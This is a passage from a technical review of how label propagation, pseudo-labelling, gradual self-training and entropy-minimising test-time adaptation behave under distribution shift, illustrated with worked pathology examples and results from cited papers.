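On a chain, the score rises from 0 at A to 1 at B, and each edge's share of the rise is proportional to 1 divided by its weight. Here those numbers are 1, 10 and 1, so the score is 1/12 at u1 and 11/12 at u2.

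Suppose the unlabelled patches come from a new hospital, whose stain makes u2 look more like normal tissue. This moves u2 towards u1 and away from B, so the weights become 1, 1 and 0.1.

| | Weights along the chain | Score of u1 | Score of u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1, 0.1, 1 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| After the shift | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The tumour patch now gets the label "normal". Its score is also far from the undecided value of 0.5, so a pathologist who checked only the borderline patches would miss it.

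A moderate shift is enough to do this. With the exponential weights above, and edges only between adjacent patches, the original ratios place A, u1, u2 and B at 0, 1, 3.37 and 4.37 on a line measured in units of σ. The shift moves u2 from 3.37 to 2, close to the midpoint between A and B, but its score is much closer to A's than to B's because u1 is nearby and relays A's label. The label of u2 becomes wrong once u2 drops below about 2.57, while it is still nearer to B than to A. The same relaying carries labels correctly around the two moons.

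The quantity that the method minimises gives no warning either. The sum of W_ij(f_i − f_j)² is 1/12 both before and after the shift.

Whether label spreading avoids the mistake depends on α. With α at 0.99, u2's score for class 0 is about three times its score for class 1. At 0.5, influence fades faster along the chain, and class 1 scores slightly higher. Choosing the better value would require labels from the new hospital. Even without a shift, Zhou and colleagues knew of no reliable way to choose such settings with very few labels. When they compared methods, they used each method's best settings for everything except α.

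### Clusters with weak ties or none

In the chain, every patch had a strong path to a label. But if each patch is joined only to its few nearest neighbours, the new hospital's patches can form a cluster with no path to any labelled node. Each score in the cluster then has to equal the average of its neighbours' scores, and any constant satisfies this, including all zeros or all ones. The matrix D_uu − W_uu therefore has no inverse, label propagation has no unique solution, and the result of repeated averaging depends on the starting scores. Label spreading does have a unique solution, but it gives the cluster a score of zero for every class, so the label depends on how the software breaks ties.

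Exponential weights never reach zero, so they avoid this problem, but the alternative can be worse. Take a tight cluster whose edges to class 0 have a tiny total weight ε, and whose edges to class 1 have a total weight of 2ε. Because the edges inside the cluster are so much heavier, all its patches have nearly the same score f. In the final state, the pull towards 0 balances the pull towards 1:

ε(f − 0) = 2ε(1 − f)

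This gives f = 2/3 throughout the cluster, whatever its true label. The strength ε cancels and the score depends only on the ratio between the two ties, so a cluster with almost no connection to the labelled data gets the same score as one with a modest connection.

With exponential weights, small differences in distance can make that ratio extreme. Suppose the cluster is 10σ from a labelled patch of class 1 and 10.07σ from one of class 0. The ratio is about 2 to 1. If the class 0 patch is instead 10.46σ away, the score rises to about 0.99, even though the cluster is far from both patches. A score near 1 can therefore mean only that one very weak tie is stronger than another.

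The two-cluster example from the previous section shows the same weakness. Label propagation gives class 1 to the target cluster at 1, which overlaps the source's class 1, then spreads that label to the cluster at 3. The graph is the same in worlds A, B and C, so the method assigns the same labels in all three, but they are fully correct only in world C.

### Unlabelled data that drift away from the labels

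Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested both algorithms on real data as the unlabelled examples drifted away from the labelled ones, in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*. Their hardest tabular dataset, "letter", describes letters of the alphabet by numerical features. They ranked each class's examples by distance from the class's centre. They took five labelled examples per class and the test set from the nearer half, and the drifting unlabelled examples from the outer half. The paper's description of the next step is garbled in places, but the unlabelled examples appear to come from bands increasingly far from the centre as the shift level rises from 0 to 1.

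Only the unlabelled data differed, so this is unlabelled mismatch rather than a shift in deployment. As a baseline, Jia and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used supervised method based on decision trees, on the labelled examples alone. They did the same with two smaller tables, "wine" and "iris", averaging three runs at each of six shift levels.

| Data | XGBoost, labels only | Label propagation, no drift → worst level | Label spreading, no drift → worst level |
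|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 64.3% | 62.9% → 48.6% | 65.3% → 56.3% |
| Wine | 87.2% | 94.4% → 90.9% | 93.9% → 89.9% |
| Iris | 94.0% | 97.3% → 97.0% | 97.3% → 96.7% |

On the letter dataset, label propagation lost 14.3 percentage points and label spreading lost 9.0. The benchmark's average worst-case loss, over all methods and all tests with differing distributions, was 2.8 points. On the wine and iris datasets, both methods outperformed XGBoost even at their worst.

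XGBoost ignores the unlabelled data, but it is also a different kind of classifier, so comparing it with label propagation does not isolate the effect of that data. Label propagation was already slightly behind XGBoost on the letter dataset before any drift. The fall from 62.9% to 48.6% is better evidence of harm, because only the unlabelled data changed. Jia and colleagues left both graph methods at the default settings of the scikit-learn software library, so a better choice of σ might have made the fall smaller.

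The way Jia and colleagues selected the data may explain this, though they did not test this explanation. An atypical example of one letter can look like a typical example of another. The outer half keeps the atypical example but leaves out the typical ones it resembles, so the true label of an input in that region can differ between the labelled and unlabelled data, and the shift is no longer purely a covariate shift. As with u2, an unlabelled example can also sit beside labelled examples of the wrong class and pass their label on. This should happen less often when there are few classes and they lie far apart, as in iris.

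The image and text experiments tested only methods that train neural networks, so they did not include label propagation. In the image experiments, the labelled and test images came from one of three collections (ImageNet, Caltech and Pascal), and a growing share of the unlabelled images came from another. With labels from ImageNet and unlabelled images from Caltech, pseudo-labelling scored 90.8% with no drift and 90.7% at worst, against 90.9% for supervised training. FreeMatch, which accepts pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold that it adjusts during training, fell from 91.6% to 83.2%. With the two collections swapped, pseudo-labelling scored 94.9% with no drift and averaged 95.3% over all levels of drift.

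The text experiment produced a larger gain. The labelled and test data were IMDB film reviews, and Amazon reviews gradually replaced the unlabelled film reviews. Pseudo-labelling scored 54.5% with no drift and averaged 63.4% over all levels of drift, compared with 57.1% for supervised training. But 54.5% is barely better than guessing whether a review is good or bad, and accuracy varied widely between levels, so three runs are weak evidence that Amazon reviews help.

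These results don't establish that images and text are safer than tables, because the methods differ and the image and text networks were pretrained on large outside collections, which may have brought the two sources of data closer together before the experiment began. The choice of method also matters. On the letter dataset, FreeMatch fell from 62.9% to 40.6%, further than label propagation, while pseudo-labelling lost only 1.5 points.

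A hospital that wants labels for unfamiliar slides would need to know the accuracy on the outer examples, which the letter experiment does not measure.

### When the edges themselves change

In these examples, the edge weights came from distances between inputs. Some datasets already include edges, such as citations between papers or friendships between users. A shift in such data can change which nodes are connected without changing the nodes' features.

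The most important property here is homophily, the tendency of nodes to connect to others of their own class. It can be measured by h, the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class. If a node of class 1 has ten labelled neighbours and h is 0.8, label propagation gives it a score of 0.8, which puts it in the right class. If h is 0.2, the score is 0.2, which puts it in the wrong class, as happens at every such node. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) treats a change in homophily as a form of "structure concept shift", a change in the relation between labels and edges.

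A graph's homophily, the share of its edges that join nodes of the same class, cannot be measured without labels. In a ring of four people, two from each class, half of the edges join people of the same class if classmates sit side by side, and none do if the classes alternate. If the labels are hidden, the two rings are identical. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Graph Domain Adaptation via Homophily-Agnostic Reconstructing Structure*. Because the target's homophily is unknown, they build two versions of every graph, one that favours edges between similar nodes and one that favours edges between dissimilar nodes, and align the source and target separately for each.

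Most recent work on such shifts uses graph neural networks. Like label propagation, these mix each node's information with its neighbours', but they mix the nodes' attributes and learn from labelled nodes how to classify the result. Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Matcha*, analysed a simple one that represents node i as

z_i = x_i + γ × (average of x over the neighbours of i)

where x_i is the node's attributes and γ sets how much its neighbours count. Suppose two equally common classes have attributes centred one standard deviation either side of a midpoint, and every node has ten neighbours. By their formulas, the best γ at h = 0.8 is 6, and the network is right 98% of the time. If h drops to 0.5, neighbours carry no information about the class, but a network that still uses γ = 6 keeps mixing them in. Its accuracy falls to 68%, whereas ignoring the neighbours altogether would give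 84%. Moving the decision boundary can't recover the loss, because the mixing has already blurred the classes together.

Their method, Matcha, therefore adjusts how much weight the network gives to near and distant neighbours. Distant neighbours can help even when h, the probability that adjacent nodes share a class, changes. With two equal classes and independent edges, nodes two steps apart share a class with probability h² + (1 − h)², which is 68% whether h is 0.8 or 0.2. Matcha sets the weights without any target labels, favouring those that group the nodes of each predicted class tightly and keep the groups well apart.

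Bao and colleagues trained networks on labelled graphs with h = 0.8, then adapted and tested them on unlabelled graphs with h = 0.2. They compared Matcha with Tent, which adapts a trained model by minimising entropy.

| Target graph | No adaptation | Tent alone | Matcha alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class random graph | 73.6% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Syn-Cora | 65.7% | 66.3% | 79.0% |
| Syn-Products | 37.8% | 29.1% | 69.8% |

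Tent barely helped on two of the graphs and hurt on the third. Matcha recovered a lot on all three, but the researchers had set the homophily of both the source and target graphs. On two other data sets, Twitch-E and OGB-Arxiv, they created the shift by deleting some same-class edges from the target, and Matcha added less than one percentage point. The large gains may therefore occur only with shifts as extreme as a drop in homophily from 0.8 to 0.2.

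Another option is to keep the trained network fixed and edit the target graph's edges. In *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025) tested a network trained on earlier papers in a citation graph on later ones, where 67% of the edges joined papers of the same class. Removing edges between classes improved its accuracy. On a graph where only 23% of edges joined nodes of the same class, removing the same-class edges helped. They also proved, for a random-graph model with two balanced classes, that strengthening a graph's existing tendency to join same-class or different-class nodes lowers the error of a fixed classifier.

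To apply this without test labels, Jiang and colleagues trained a second network on the training graph to predict whether an edge joins nodes of the same class. They reweighted the test graph's edges by these predictions and deleted the edges the network most confidently marked as harmful. They report improvements of up to 10.92% across nine data sets. The edge predictor learned from the training graph alone, so the method works only if same-class edges look much the same in both graphs. If a shift changes how they look, the method may delete edges that carry the right labels.

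## Pseudo-labelling when the inputs shift

Pseudo-labelling spreads labels through the model's predictions instead of the graph used in label propagation. Whether each target cluster gets the right label therefore depends on where the model's initial decision boundary falls among the clusters.

### The loop

Pseudo-labelling usually runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabelled example.
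3. Keep the predictions whose confidence, the probability the model gives to its chosen class, exceeds a threshold such as 0.95.
4. Retrain on the labelled examples and the kept predictions, treating both as true, and return to step 2.

Some versions drop the original labelled examples after the first round and retrain on pseudo-labels alone.

FixMatch builds this loop into ordinary training, with fresh pseudo-labels at every update. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image. The mild copy might be flipped or moved by a few pixels, while the strong copy might have very different colours and a blank square over part of it. The prediction on the mild copy supplies the label, and the model trains on the strong copy. Liu and Liu (2025), in *When Confidence Fails*, give the rule pixel by pixel. For a whole image, if ŷ is the predicted class of the mild copy and τ the threshold, the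 loss is

−log p(ŷ | strong copy) if p(ŷ | mild copy) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model gives the mild copy of a patch a 97% chance of being tumour and the strong copy only 60%. With τ = 0.95, the patch gets the label "tumour", and training pushes the 60% upwards. If the mild copy had scored 80%, the patch would contribute nothing until the model's confidence reached 95%. Training uses the strong copy because the prediction for the mild copy is already close to the label, so training on that copy would change the model little.

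If the label is wrong, training still raises the model's confidence in it from 60%, so the same wrong label passes the threshold more easily next time. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Rising confidence during self-training therefore isn't evidence that the labels are right.

### The two clusters again

Whether a wrong pseudo-label survives depends on the other pseudo-labels and on how the model retrains. In the two-cluster example, as before, the source clusters are one unit wide, with class 0 centred at −1, class 1 at 1 and the boundary at 0. Both clusters then move right by the same amount. The learner labels each target point according to its side of the boundary, then moves the boundary midway between the means of the two pseudo-classes.

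| Shift | Class 0 after the shift | Wrong pseudo-labels | Refitted boundary | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.1 to −0.1 | 0% | 0.4 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 25% | 0.583 | 0% |
| 1.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 | 45% | 0.713 | 9%, then 0% after another round |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 50% | None, as pseudo-class 0 is empty | 50% |

With a shift of 1, half of class 0 ends up on the wrong side. Pseudo-class 0 keeps only the points from −0.5 to 0, whose mean is −0.25. Pseudo-class 1 contains the other half of that cluster, with mean 0.25, and all of the true class 1, with mean 2. Its overall mean is

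(0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 2) / 0.75 = 1.417

The new boundary is the midpoint between −0.25 and 1.417, which is 0.583. It lies in the gap between the clusters, which now runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so it corrects every wrong label. The distant class 1 cluster pulled the boundary out of the class 0 cluster.

The same thing happens within two rounds for any shift below 1.5. At 1.5, the last of class 0 crosses the boundary, and recovery is impossible because every target point is then labelled class 1. Keeping the labelled source data in the retraining set doesn't help. With a shift of 2, class 0 starts at 0.5, and the refitted boundary stays below that however much target data the learner adds, so all of class 0 is still labelled class 1.

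The recoveries also depend on the refitting rule. A more flexible model could reproduce its pseudo-labels exactly, leaving the boundary at 0. After a shift of 1, its error would then stay at 25% however many times it retrained.

Suppose instead that the clusters move by 2 in five steps of 0.4, and the learner refits after each step. The nearest edge of class 0 starts 0.5 from the boundary, so a step of 0.4 leaves it on the correct side. Refitting then moves the boundary by 0.4 too, which restores the distance to 0.5. After five steps the boundary is at 2.0 and the error is zero, even though the clusters end up where the single shift of 2 put them.

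The intermediate data add information that was missing from the two-world argument. If class 1 had stayed in place while class 0 moved gradually to 3, the two clusters would have merged and then separated again in the unlabelled data.

### Why a threshold does not help

A confidence threshold is supposed to keep wrong labels out of the training set. After the single shift of 2, the wrongly labelled points lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the same interval class 1 occupied in the source. If confidence grows with distance from the boundary, any threshold that accepts the source's class 1 examples also accepts all of these points.

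A much stricter threshold could reject them. If the learner kept only points beyond 2, every remaining pseudo-label would be correct. But they would all be class 1, so nothing in these labels would lead the retrained model to put any target point in class 0.

A threshold can even prevent recovery. Suppose the learner accepts only points at least 0.5 from the boundary, as every source example is. After a shift of 1, this threshold rejects all of class 0 except its two edges, and so discards the labels that would have moved the boundary into the gap. A looser cut-off of 0.25 reduces the share of accepted labels that are wrong from 25% to 17%, and the boundary moves to 0.65, again inside the gap. Choosing between the two cut-offs requires some knowledge of how far the data has moved.

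### Gradual self-training

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) turned the idea of small steps into a method with a guarantee. The labelled data come from the source, and the unlabelled data come from a sequence of distributions that ends at the target. The learner starts with the source classifier, pseudo-labels the first intermediate data set, trains a new classifier on those labels alone, and repeats this for each data set in order.

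Their main analysis covers two classes and linear classifiers, whose boundary is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A limit R on the size of the weights makes each classifier aim for a margin, a distance of at least 1/R between the boundary and the data. They assume that:

- at every step, some such classifier separates the classes well, though it need not be the same one each time;
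- within each class, no point has to move further than ρ from one step to the next, where ρ is less than the margin;
- the class proportions stay the same;
- the inputs are not too large on average.

These assumptions allow p(y|x) to change, so they cover more than covariate shift. They also require each class to move little enough between neighbouring steps that it can be tracked, which amounts to assuming that labels correspond from one step to the next.

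Adapting directly to the target can fail completely under these assumptions. In one of their examples, class 1 starts at the point (1, 1) and the other class at (−1, −1). The source classifier uses only the second coordinate and makes no errors. Class 1 then moves to (1, ⅓) and then to (1, −⅓), while the other class moves in the opposite direction. Each step is ⅔ long, which is less than the margin of 1. After two steps the second coordinate has changed sign for both classes, so the source classifier gets every point wrong. Self-training on the target then fits these wrong labels perfectly, so accuracy stays at 0%.

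Retraining at the halfway point avoids this. The source classifier still labels (1, ⅓) and (−1, −⅓) correctly. To keep both points a distance of 1 from the boundary, the retrained classifier has to rely mainly on the first coordinate. That coordinate never changes, so the classifier still labels the points correctly after the second step.

### How fast errors can grow

When the source classifier is imperfect, some pseudo-labels are wrong at every step. Kumar and colleagues measure its quality with the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified point, 0 for a point that is correct by the full margin, and in between for a correct point that lies closer to the boundary. With unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that one round of self-training gives

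new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α*

where α* is the loss of the best available classifier on the new data. The argument runs as follows:

- A point that moves by at most ρ can cross the boundary only if it was already misclassified or lay within ρ of it. Such a point had a loss of at least 1 − ρR, so the share of wrong pseudo-labels is at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρR.
- These labels can do harm twice. They make the best classifier look worse than it is during training, and they can make the classifier that training selects look better than it is. Hence the factor of 2.

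After T steps, the loss is at most (2/(1 − ρR))^(T+1) times the source loss. If each step is half the margin, 2/(1 − ρR) equals 4. A source loss of 0.1% then gives a bound of 26% after three steps and more than 100% after four, at which point the bound guarantees nothing.

Kumar and colleagues show that errors can grow exponentially, using an example with points on a line, a boundary at 0 and a margin of 1. The negative class stays at −10. Most of the positive class is at 1, but some positive points, say 1% of the data, are just left of the boundary and are misclassified. A small batch of positive points moves from 1 to 0.5, where it is still classified correctly, and then joins the misclassified group. Each later batch does the same and is twice as large as the one before. While a batch is at 0.5, it pulls the boundary left, but the misclassified group is slightly larger, and its wrong labels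 keep the boundary in place. The error rises from 1% to 1.5%, 2.5%, 4.5%, 8.5%, 16.5% and, after 12 steps, 32.5%.

The original example puts the misclassified group at −0.1, but with the ramp loss that would let the boundary move left and fix every error. Correcting this to −0.49 holds the boundary in place, and each step is still shorter than the margin.

The cluster assumption holds at every step of the example, since a wide empty gap separates the classes and a boundary at −5 would never make a mistake. Self-training fails because small groups keep leaving their cluster and crossing a boundary that is in the wrong place to begin with.

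Such behaviour may be rare in practice. Kumar and colleagues prove that if each class follows a spherical Gaussian distribution, the shifts are small and unlabelled data are unlimited, a classifier that starts close enough to the best one for the source becomes the best one for the target.

### The order of the unlabelled data

They tested the method on three data sets. The first was synthetic, with two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions that moved over ten intermediate steps. The second used images of handwritten digits, rotated by 0 to 5 degrees in the source, 5 to 60 degrees in the intermediate data and 55 to 60 degrees in the target. The third used American school portraits labelled by gender. The source was the first 2,000 photographs, from 1905 to 1935, the target was 2,000 from 1969 to 1973, and the unlabelled intermediate data were 14,000 from the years between. At each round of self-training,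 they discarded the 10% of examples with the least confident predictions.

| Target accuracy | Synthetic | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, no adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

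The last two rows use the same unlabelled data, so the difference between them comes from its order. Ordering the data adds almost 50 points of accuracy on the digits and about 5 on the portraits, the only one of the three datasets where the shift was not artificial. The source classifier had scored about 98% on portraits from its own period, so gradual self-training recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the shift.

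Gradual self-training also needs the inputs themselves to change gradually, and a slow change in their proportions is not enough. In another experiment on the digits, Kumar and colleagues kept the same source and target but changed the intermediate sets. Each of the 20 sets mixed upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and the share of rotated digits rose by 5 percentage points each time. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, no better than direct adaptation, because every rotated digit was about 55 degrees from anything the classifier could label reliably. A hospital that introduced a very different stain on a few more slides each month would have the same problem, but the method might work well for a stain that faded over several years.

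Retraining must also change the model's predictions if it is to help. A linear classifier can fit its own pseudo-labels better by multiplying all its weights by a large number, which changes none of its predictions. Limiting the size of the weights, a form of regularisation, prevents this. Retraining on soft pseudo-labels, which record the model's probabilities rather than its chosen class, can also leave the model unchanged, because the existing model already fits them as well as possible.

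The experiments support this reasoning. On the rotated digits, gradual self-training scored 83.8% with regularisation and hard labels, 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels. More data did not close the gap between the regularised and unregularised networks. In a version where the same images appeared at every angle, increasing the number of images from 2,000 to 20,000 left the unregularised network at about 55%, while the regularised one scored between 87% and 93%.

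### A bound that grows more slowly

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one in which the number of steps T is added rather than multiplied. If ε₀ is the source error, n the number of examples at each step and Δ the average distance between neighbouring distributions, the target error is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

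The O and Õ leave out constants, and Õ also leaves out logarithms. TΔ is the length of the path from source to target, so detours increase the error bound. Increasing T along a path of fixed length makes the T/√n term larger and the last term smaller, which implies a best number of steps. There was also a best number in the experiments, which included the portraits and rotated digits.

This does not contradict the exponential example, because the two analyses measure distance differently. Kumar and colleagues define it as the furthest that any point has to move, so a step is the same size whether 1% or 16% of the data move. Wang and colleagues allow measures that also depend on how many points move. Under such measures, the distance doubles when the batch size doubles, and the error grows in proportion to the distance.

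Their bound limits how much a shift can increase the loss, but it does not show that retraining helps. One of their lemmas bounds the change in any fixed classifier's loss between two distributions by a constant times the distance between them. A source classifier that was never retrained would therefore also have a loss of at most ε₀ + O(TΔ). The case for gradual self-training still rests on the margin argument and the experiments.

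### Confident mistakes and new recording sites

Networks often make confident mistakes even without a shift. Liu and Liu studied segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Their labelled, unlabelled and test images came from the same benchmarks. Right and wrong predictions overlapped so much at high confidence that a confidence threshold separated them poorly. They attribute this to neural networks' overconfidence, which they say worsens when labels are scarce. Their method therefore considers both the network's confidence and how it spreads the remaining probability over the other classes.

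The method scored 76.8% on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions when trained with 92 labelled images from the PASCAL benchmark. UniMatch, the mild-and-strong scheme it builds on, scored 75.2%, and training on the labelled images alone scored 45.4%, so most of the gain over labelled-only training came without the new selection rule. Pseudo-labelling can evidently work despite many confident mistakes when the labelled and unlabelled data match.

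Evidence from shifted data is more mixed. In *MAST*, Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find animal sounds in rainforest recordings from Indonesia. The labels covered a single day at one site, and the unlabelled pool was about 660 hours of rainforest audio. They tested the detector on the labelled site and day, and on other sites. This is the adaptation setting to the extent that the pool represents the test sites. In each round of self-training, they trained the detector on pseudo-labels and then again on the expert labels.

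At other sites, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.447 to 0.544 after one round and 0.572 after two. F1 is high only if the detector finds most sounds and raises few false alarms. On the labelled site and day, the score fell from 0.792 to 0.676 after one round, then rose to 0.734 after two. On a second collection, of bird sounds in Spain, two-stage self-training improved results both at other sites and on data like the labelled set.

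The order of training was crucial here too. Without self-training, the detector's F1 at the other rainforest sites was 0.447. With only the first stage, it dropped to 0.214, because the detector missed 88% of the sounds. Mixing the pseudo-labels and expert labels in a single stage gave 0.259, and 84% of the detections were false alarms. The simple loop would therefore have made the detector worse at the sites where it needed to improve.

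### Language models that learn from their own majority

Language models can also train on pseudo-labels. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the attempts that match it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with maths problems and tested the model on separate competition problems. On two of three training sets, the results were comparable to training on the correct answers. On the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, as the model began giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. Training on only the easiest third of that set delayed the collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that reached the correct result in its reasoning but then answered "0",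 the answer all its attempts agreed on. However, training on majority answers can also correct a wrong majority. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a model for 20 steps and tested it on different problems, including 66 hard ones where its majority answer had been wrong before training. After training, the majority was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would explain, although training on correct answers still gave better final results. They found that wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In a separate test, reversing 20% of the rewards at random barely changed the direction of training, whereas reversing the same share according to response length changed it drastically. Distribution shift tends to produce systematic mistakes, as in the two-cluster example,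 where every wrong pseudo-label puts a class 0 point in class 1.

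## Entropy minimisation and clusters that merge inside the model

The clusters in the two-cluster example were intervals of brightness, a raw reading. A deep network instead turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer divides the space of features into classes. The clusters that matter to such a network are therefore clusters of features, and a distribution shift can bring two of them together even when the task has not changed.

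Suppose a model maps each patch x to features z, and every patch at hospital A with features near a certain z is normal. At hospital B, a new stain gives some tumour patches the same features, so that half the patches near z are tumour. A pathologist would label each patch exactly as before, so p(y|x) is unchanged and the shift in the images is a covariate shift. But the chance of tumour given z has risen from 0 to 50%, which is a concept shift in the features.

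In a milder failure that can look much the same, one class drifts across the boundary but stays separate from the other, so moving the boundary would fix the labels. If the classes overlap, no boundary in those features can separate them.

### Entropy and Tent

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads probability over the classes:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

With two classes and natural logarithms, a 50:50 prediction has an entropy of 0.693, a 90:10 prediction 0.325 and a 99:1 prediction 0.056. Raising the predicted probability that a patch is normal from 90% to 99% therefore lowers the entropy by 0.269, whether or not the patch is normal.

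Minimising entropy resembles pseudo-labelling without a threshold, since it strengthens whichever class the network already rates most probable. Retraining on fixed soft pseudo-labels can leave a network unchanged, but in entropy minimisation the target probabilities move with the predictions, so making them more extreme lowers the loss.

Test-time adaptation applies this to a trained network while it is in use, with unlabelled target data and no access to the source data. The best-known method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal measurements. For each batch of target images:

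1. Each layer subtracts the mean of a measurement and divides by its standard deviation. Tent computes both from the target batch, replacing the values from the source.
2. The layer multiplies the result by a number γ and adds a number β. Tent adjusts γ and β to lower the average entropy of the batch's predictions.

Tent updates less than 1% of the network's parameters. It leaves the final layer unchanged, so the features move while the boundary stays fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes later methods that also update prompts, small added modules or the whole network.

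Wang and colleagues tested Tent in the adaptation setting. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had an error rate of 40.8% on severely corrupted ones. The first step alone reduced the error to 17.3%, and adding entropy minimisation reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the first step. With labelled photographs of house numbers as the source and handwritten digits as the target, Tent reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

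Entropy minimisation also assumes that a confident answer exists. In a cluster where every input has a 55% chance of being tumour, the correct probabilities have high entropy, and the method would move the network's predictions away from them. Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested six entropy-based methods on emotional speech, where listeners may reasonably disagree about the label. They adapted and evaluated each network on speech that differed from its labelled training data, for example by switching from acted to improvised dialogue. The six methods' average accuracy was below that of the unadapted network in all five comparisons, though mostly by less than two points. They attribute this to the ambiguity of emotions. But on improvised dialogue, methods that did not retrain the network barely helped either, so the shift itself may be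 hard to adapt to.

### From a tilt to a single class

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces the worst failures to the state of the features before adaptation begins. In its account, a shift moves part of one class across the fixed boundary, so the network predicts the other class too often, which the paper calls "prediction bias". Entropy minimisation then tightens the mixed group on the wrong side of the boundary and, because nearby examples receive similar updates, draws more of them into the group. The bias grows with each update until nearly every prediction is the same class.

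One network was trained on labelled Camelyon patches from hospital 2 and adapted to unlabelled patches from hospital 4 or 5. Another was trained on clean ImageNet photographs and adapted to the same kinds of photograph with heavy artificial fog. The predicted shares come from target images held out from adaptation.

| Source → target | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
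| Hospital 2 → 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 → 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean → fog, level 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before adaptation, the network labelled only 15.0% of patches at hospital 5 as tumour when 50.4% were, so it missed at least 70% of the tumour patches. Adaptation made it miss all of them. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog resembles the steam around a geyser, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

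Matching the true share of normal patches at hospital 4 does not prove that individual labels are right. The figures for this hospital also conflict. With 62.8% of patches labelled normal, the network must have missed at least 26% of tumours, which limits its balanced accuracy to 87%, but elsewhere the paper gives 92.2% for what appears to be the same network and hospital.

A small calculation shows why a mild tilt might be harmless and a large one fatal. Let s be a patch's score for normal over tumour, so that the network's probability of normal is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The slope of the entropy is

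dH/ds = −s · p(1 − p)

Lowering entropy therefore pushes scores away from zero. A prediction with 90% confidence has a score of about 2.2 or −2.2 and receives a push of 0.198.

Suppose the network labels 85 of 100 patches normal and 15 tumour, all with 90% confidence, and an update can only add the same amount b to every patch's log-odds of being normal. Minimising entropy pushes b up for the 85 patches and down for the 15. The upward push is stronger, so b rises past 2.2, at which point the 15 tumour patches are labelled normal too. With a split of 63 to 37, b settles at about 0.9. Confidence is then 96% for patches labelled normal and 79% for those labelled tumour, but no label has changed. The labels merge when the split is more uneven than about 65 to 35, and this threshold is closer to an even split if the network starts out less confident.

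This calculation does not use the true labels, so a correct split of 85 to 15 would collapse just as surely as a mistaken one. It also leaves out the fact that real updates can move some patches differently from others. If they could not, adaptation could not have improved the predicted shares at hospital 4.

### Why adaptation helps before it fails

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the improvements. They took a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs and ran Tent on it for 50,000 updates, using artificially corrupted photographs. They measured how tight and well separated the feature clusters were, and how far the cluster centres were from the centres of the clean classes.

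The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. Their distance from the clean classes changed little while accuracy rose but grew while it fell. During the decline, larger increases in distance tended to accompany larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). Tightening thus helps as long as the clusters stay close to the regions that the final layer learned to recognise. However, the distance measure pairs clusters with classes to minimise the average distance, without checking that each cluster contains the class it is paired with, so a failure of label correspondence could go undetected.

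Adaptation can improve accuracy even when the network initially misclassifies every image it adapts on. Press and colleagues removed all the images that the network initially classified correctly, 45% of the set, and adapted it on the rest. Accuracy on separate images with the same corruption still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the images. The same γ and β apply to every image, so an update from a misclassified image can still improve the features of others.

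That experiment used noise at level 3 of 5. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test at level 5, with images arriving one at a time. When Tent adapted on only the misclassified images, its accuracy on the full corrupted set averaged 21.7% across five networks, compared with 29.0% without adaptation. Tolerance of wrong labels evidently has limits, though the two tests differed in more than severity.

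### The trivial solution

Chen and colleagues start by observing that a network minimises entropy if it gives every image the same class with complete confidence, because the entropy of its predictions is then zero. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem for a single image, and relied on optimising shared parameters over a whole batch to prevent it. But the entropy is also zero when every image in a batch is given the same class with complete confidence.

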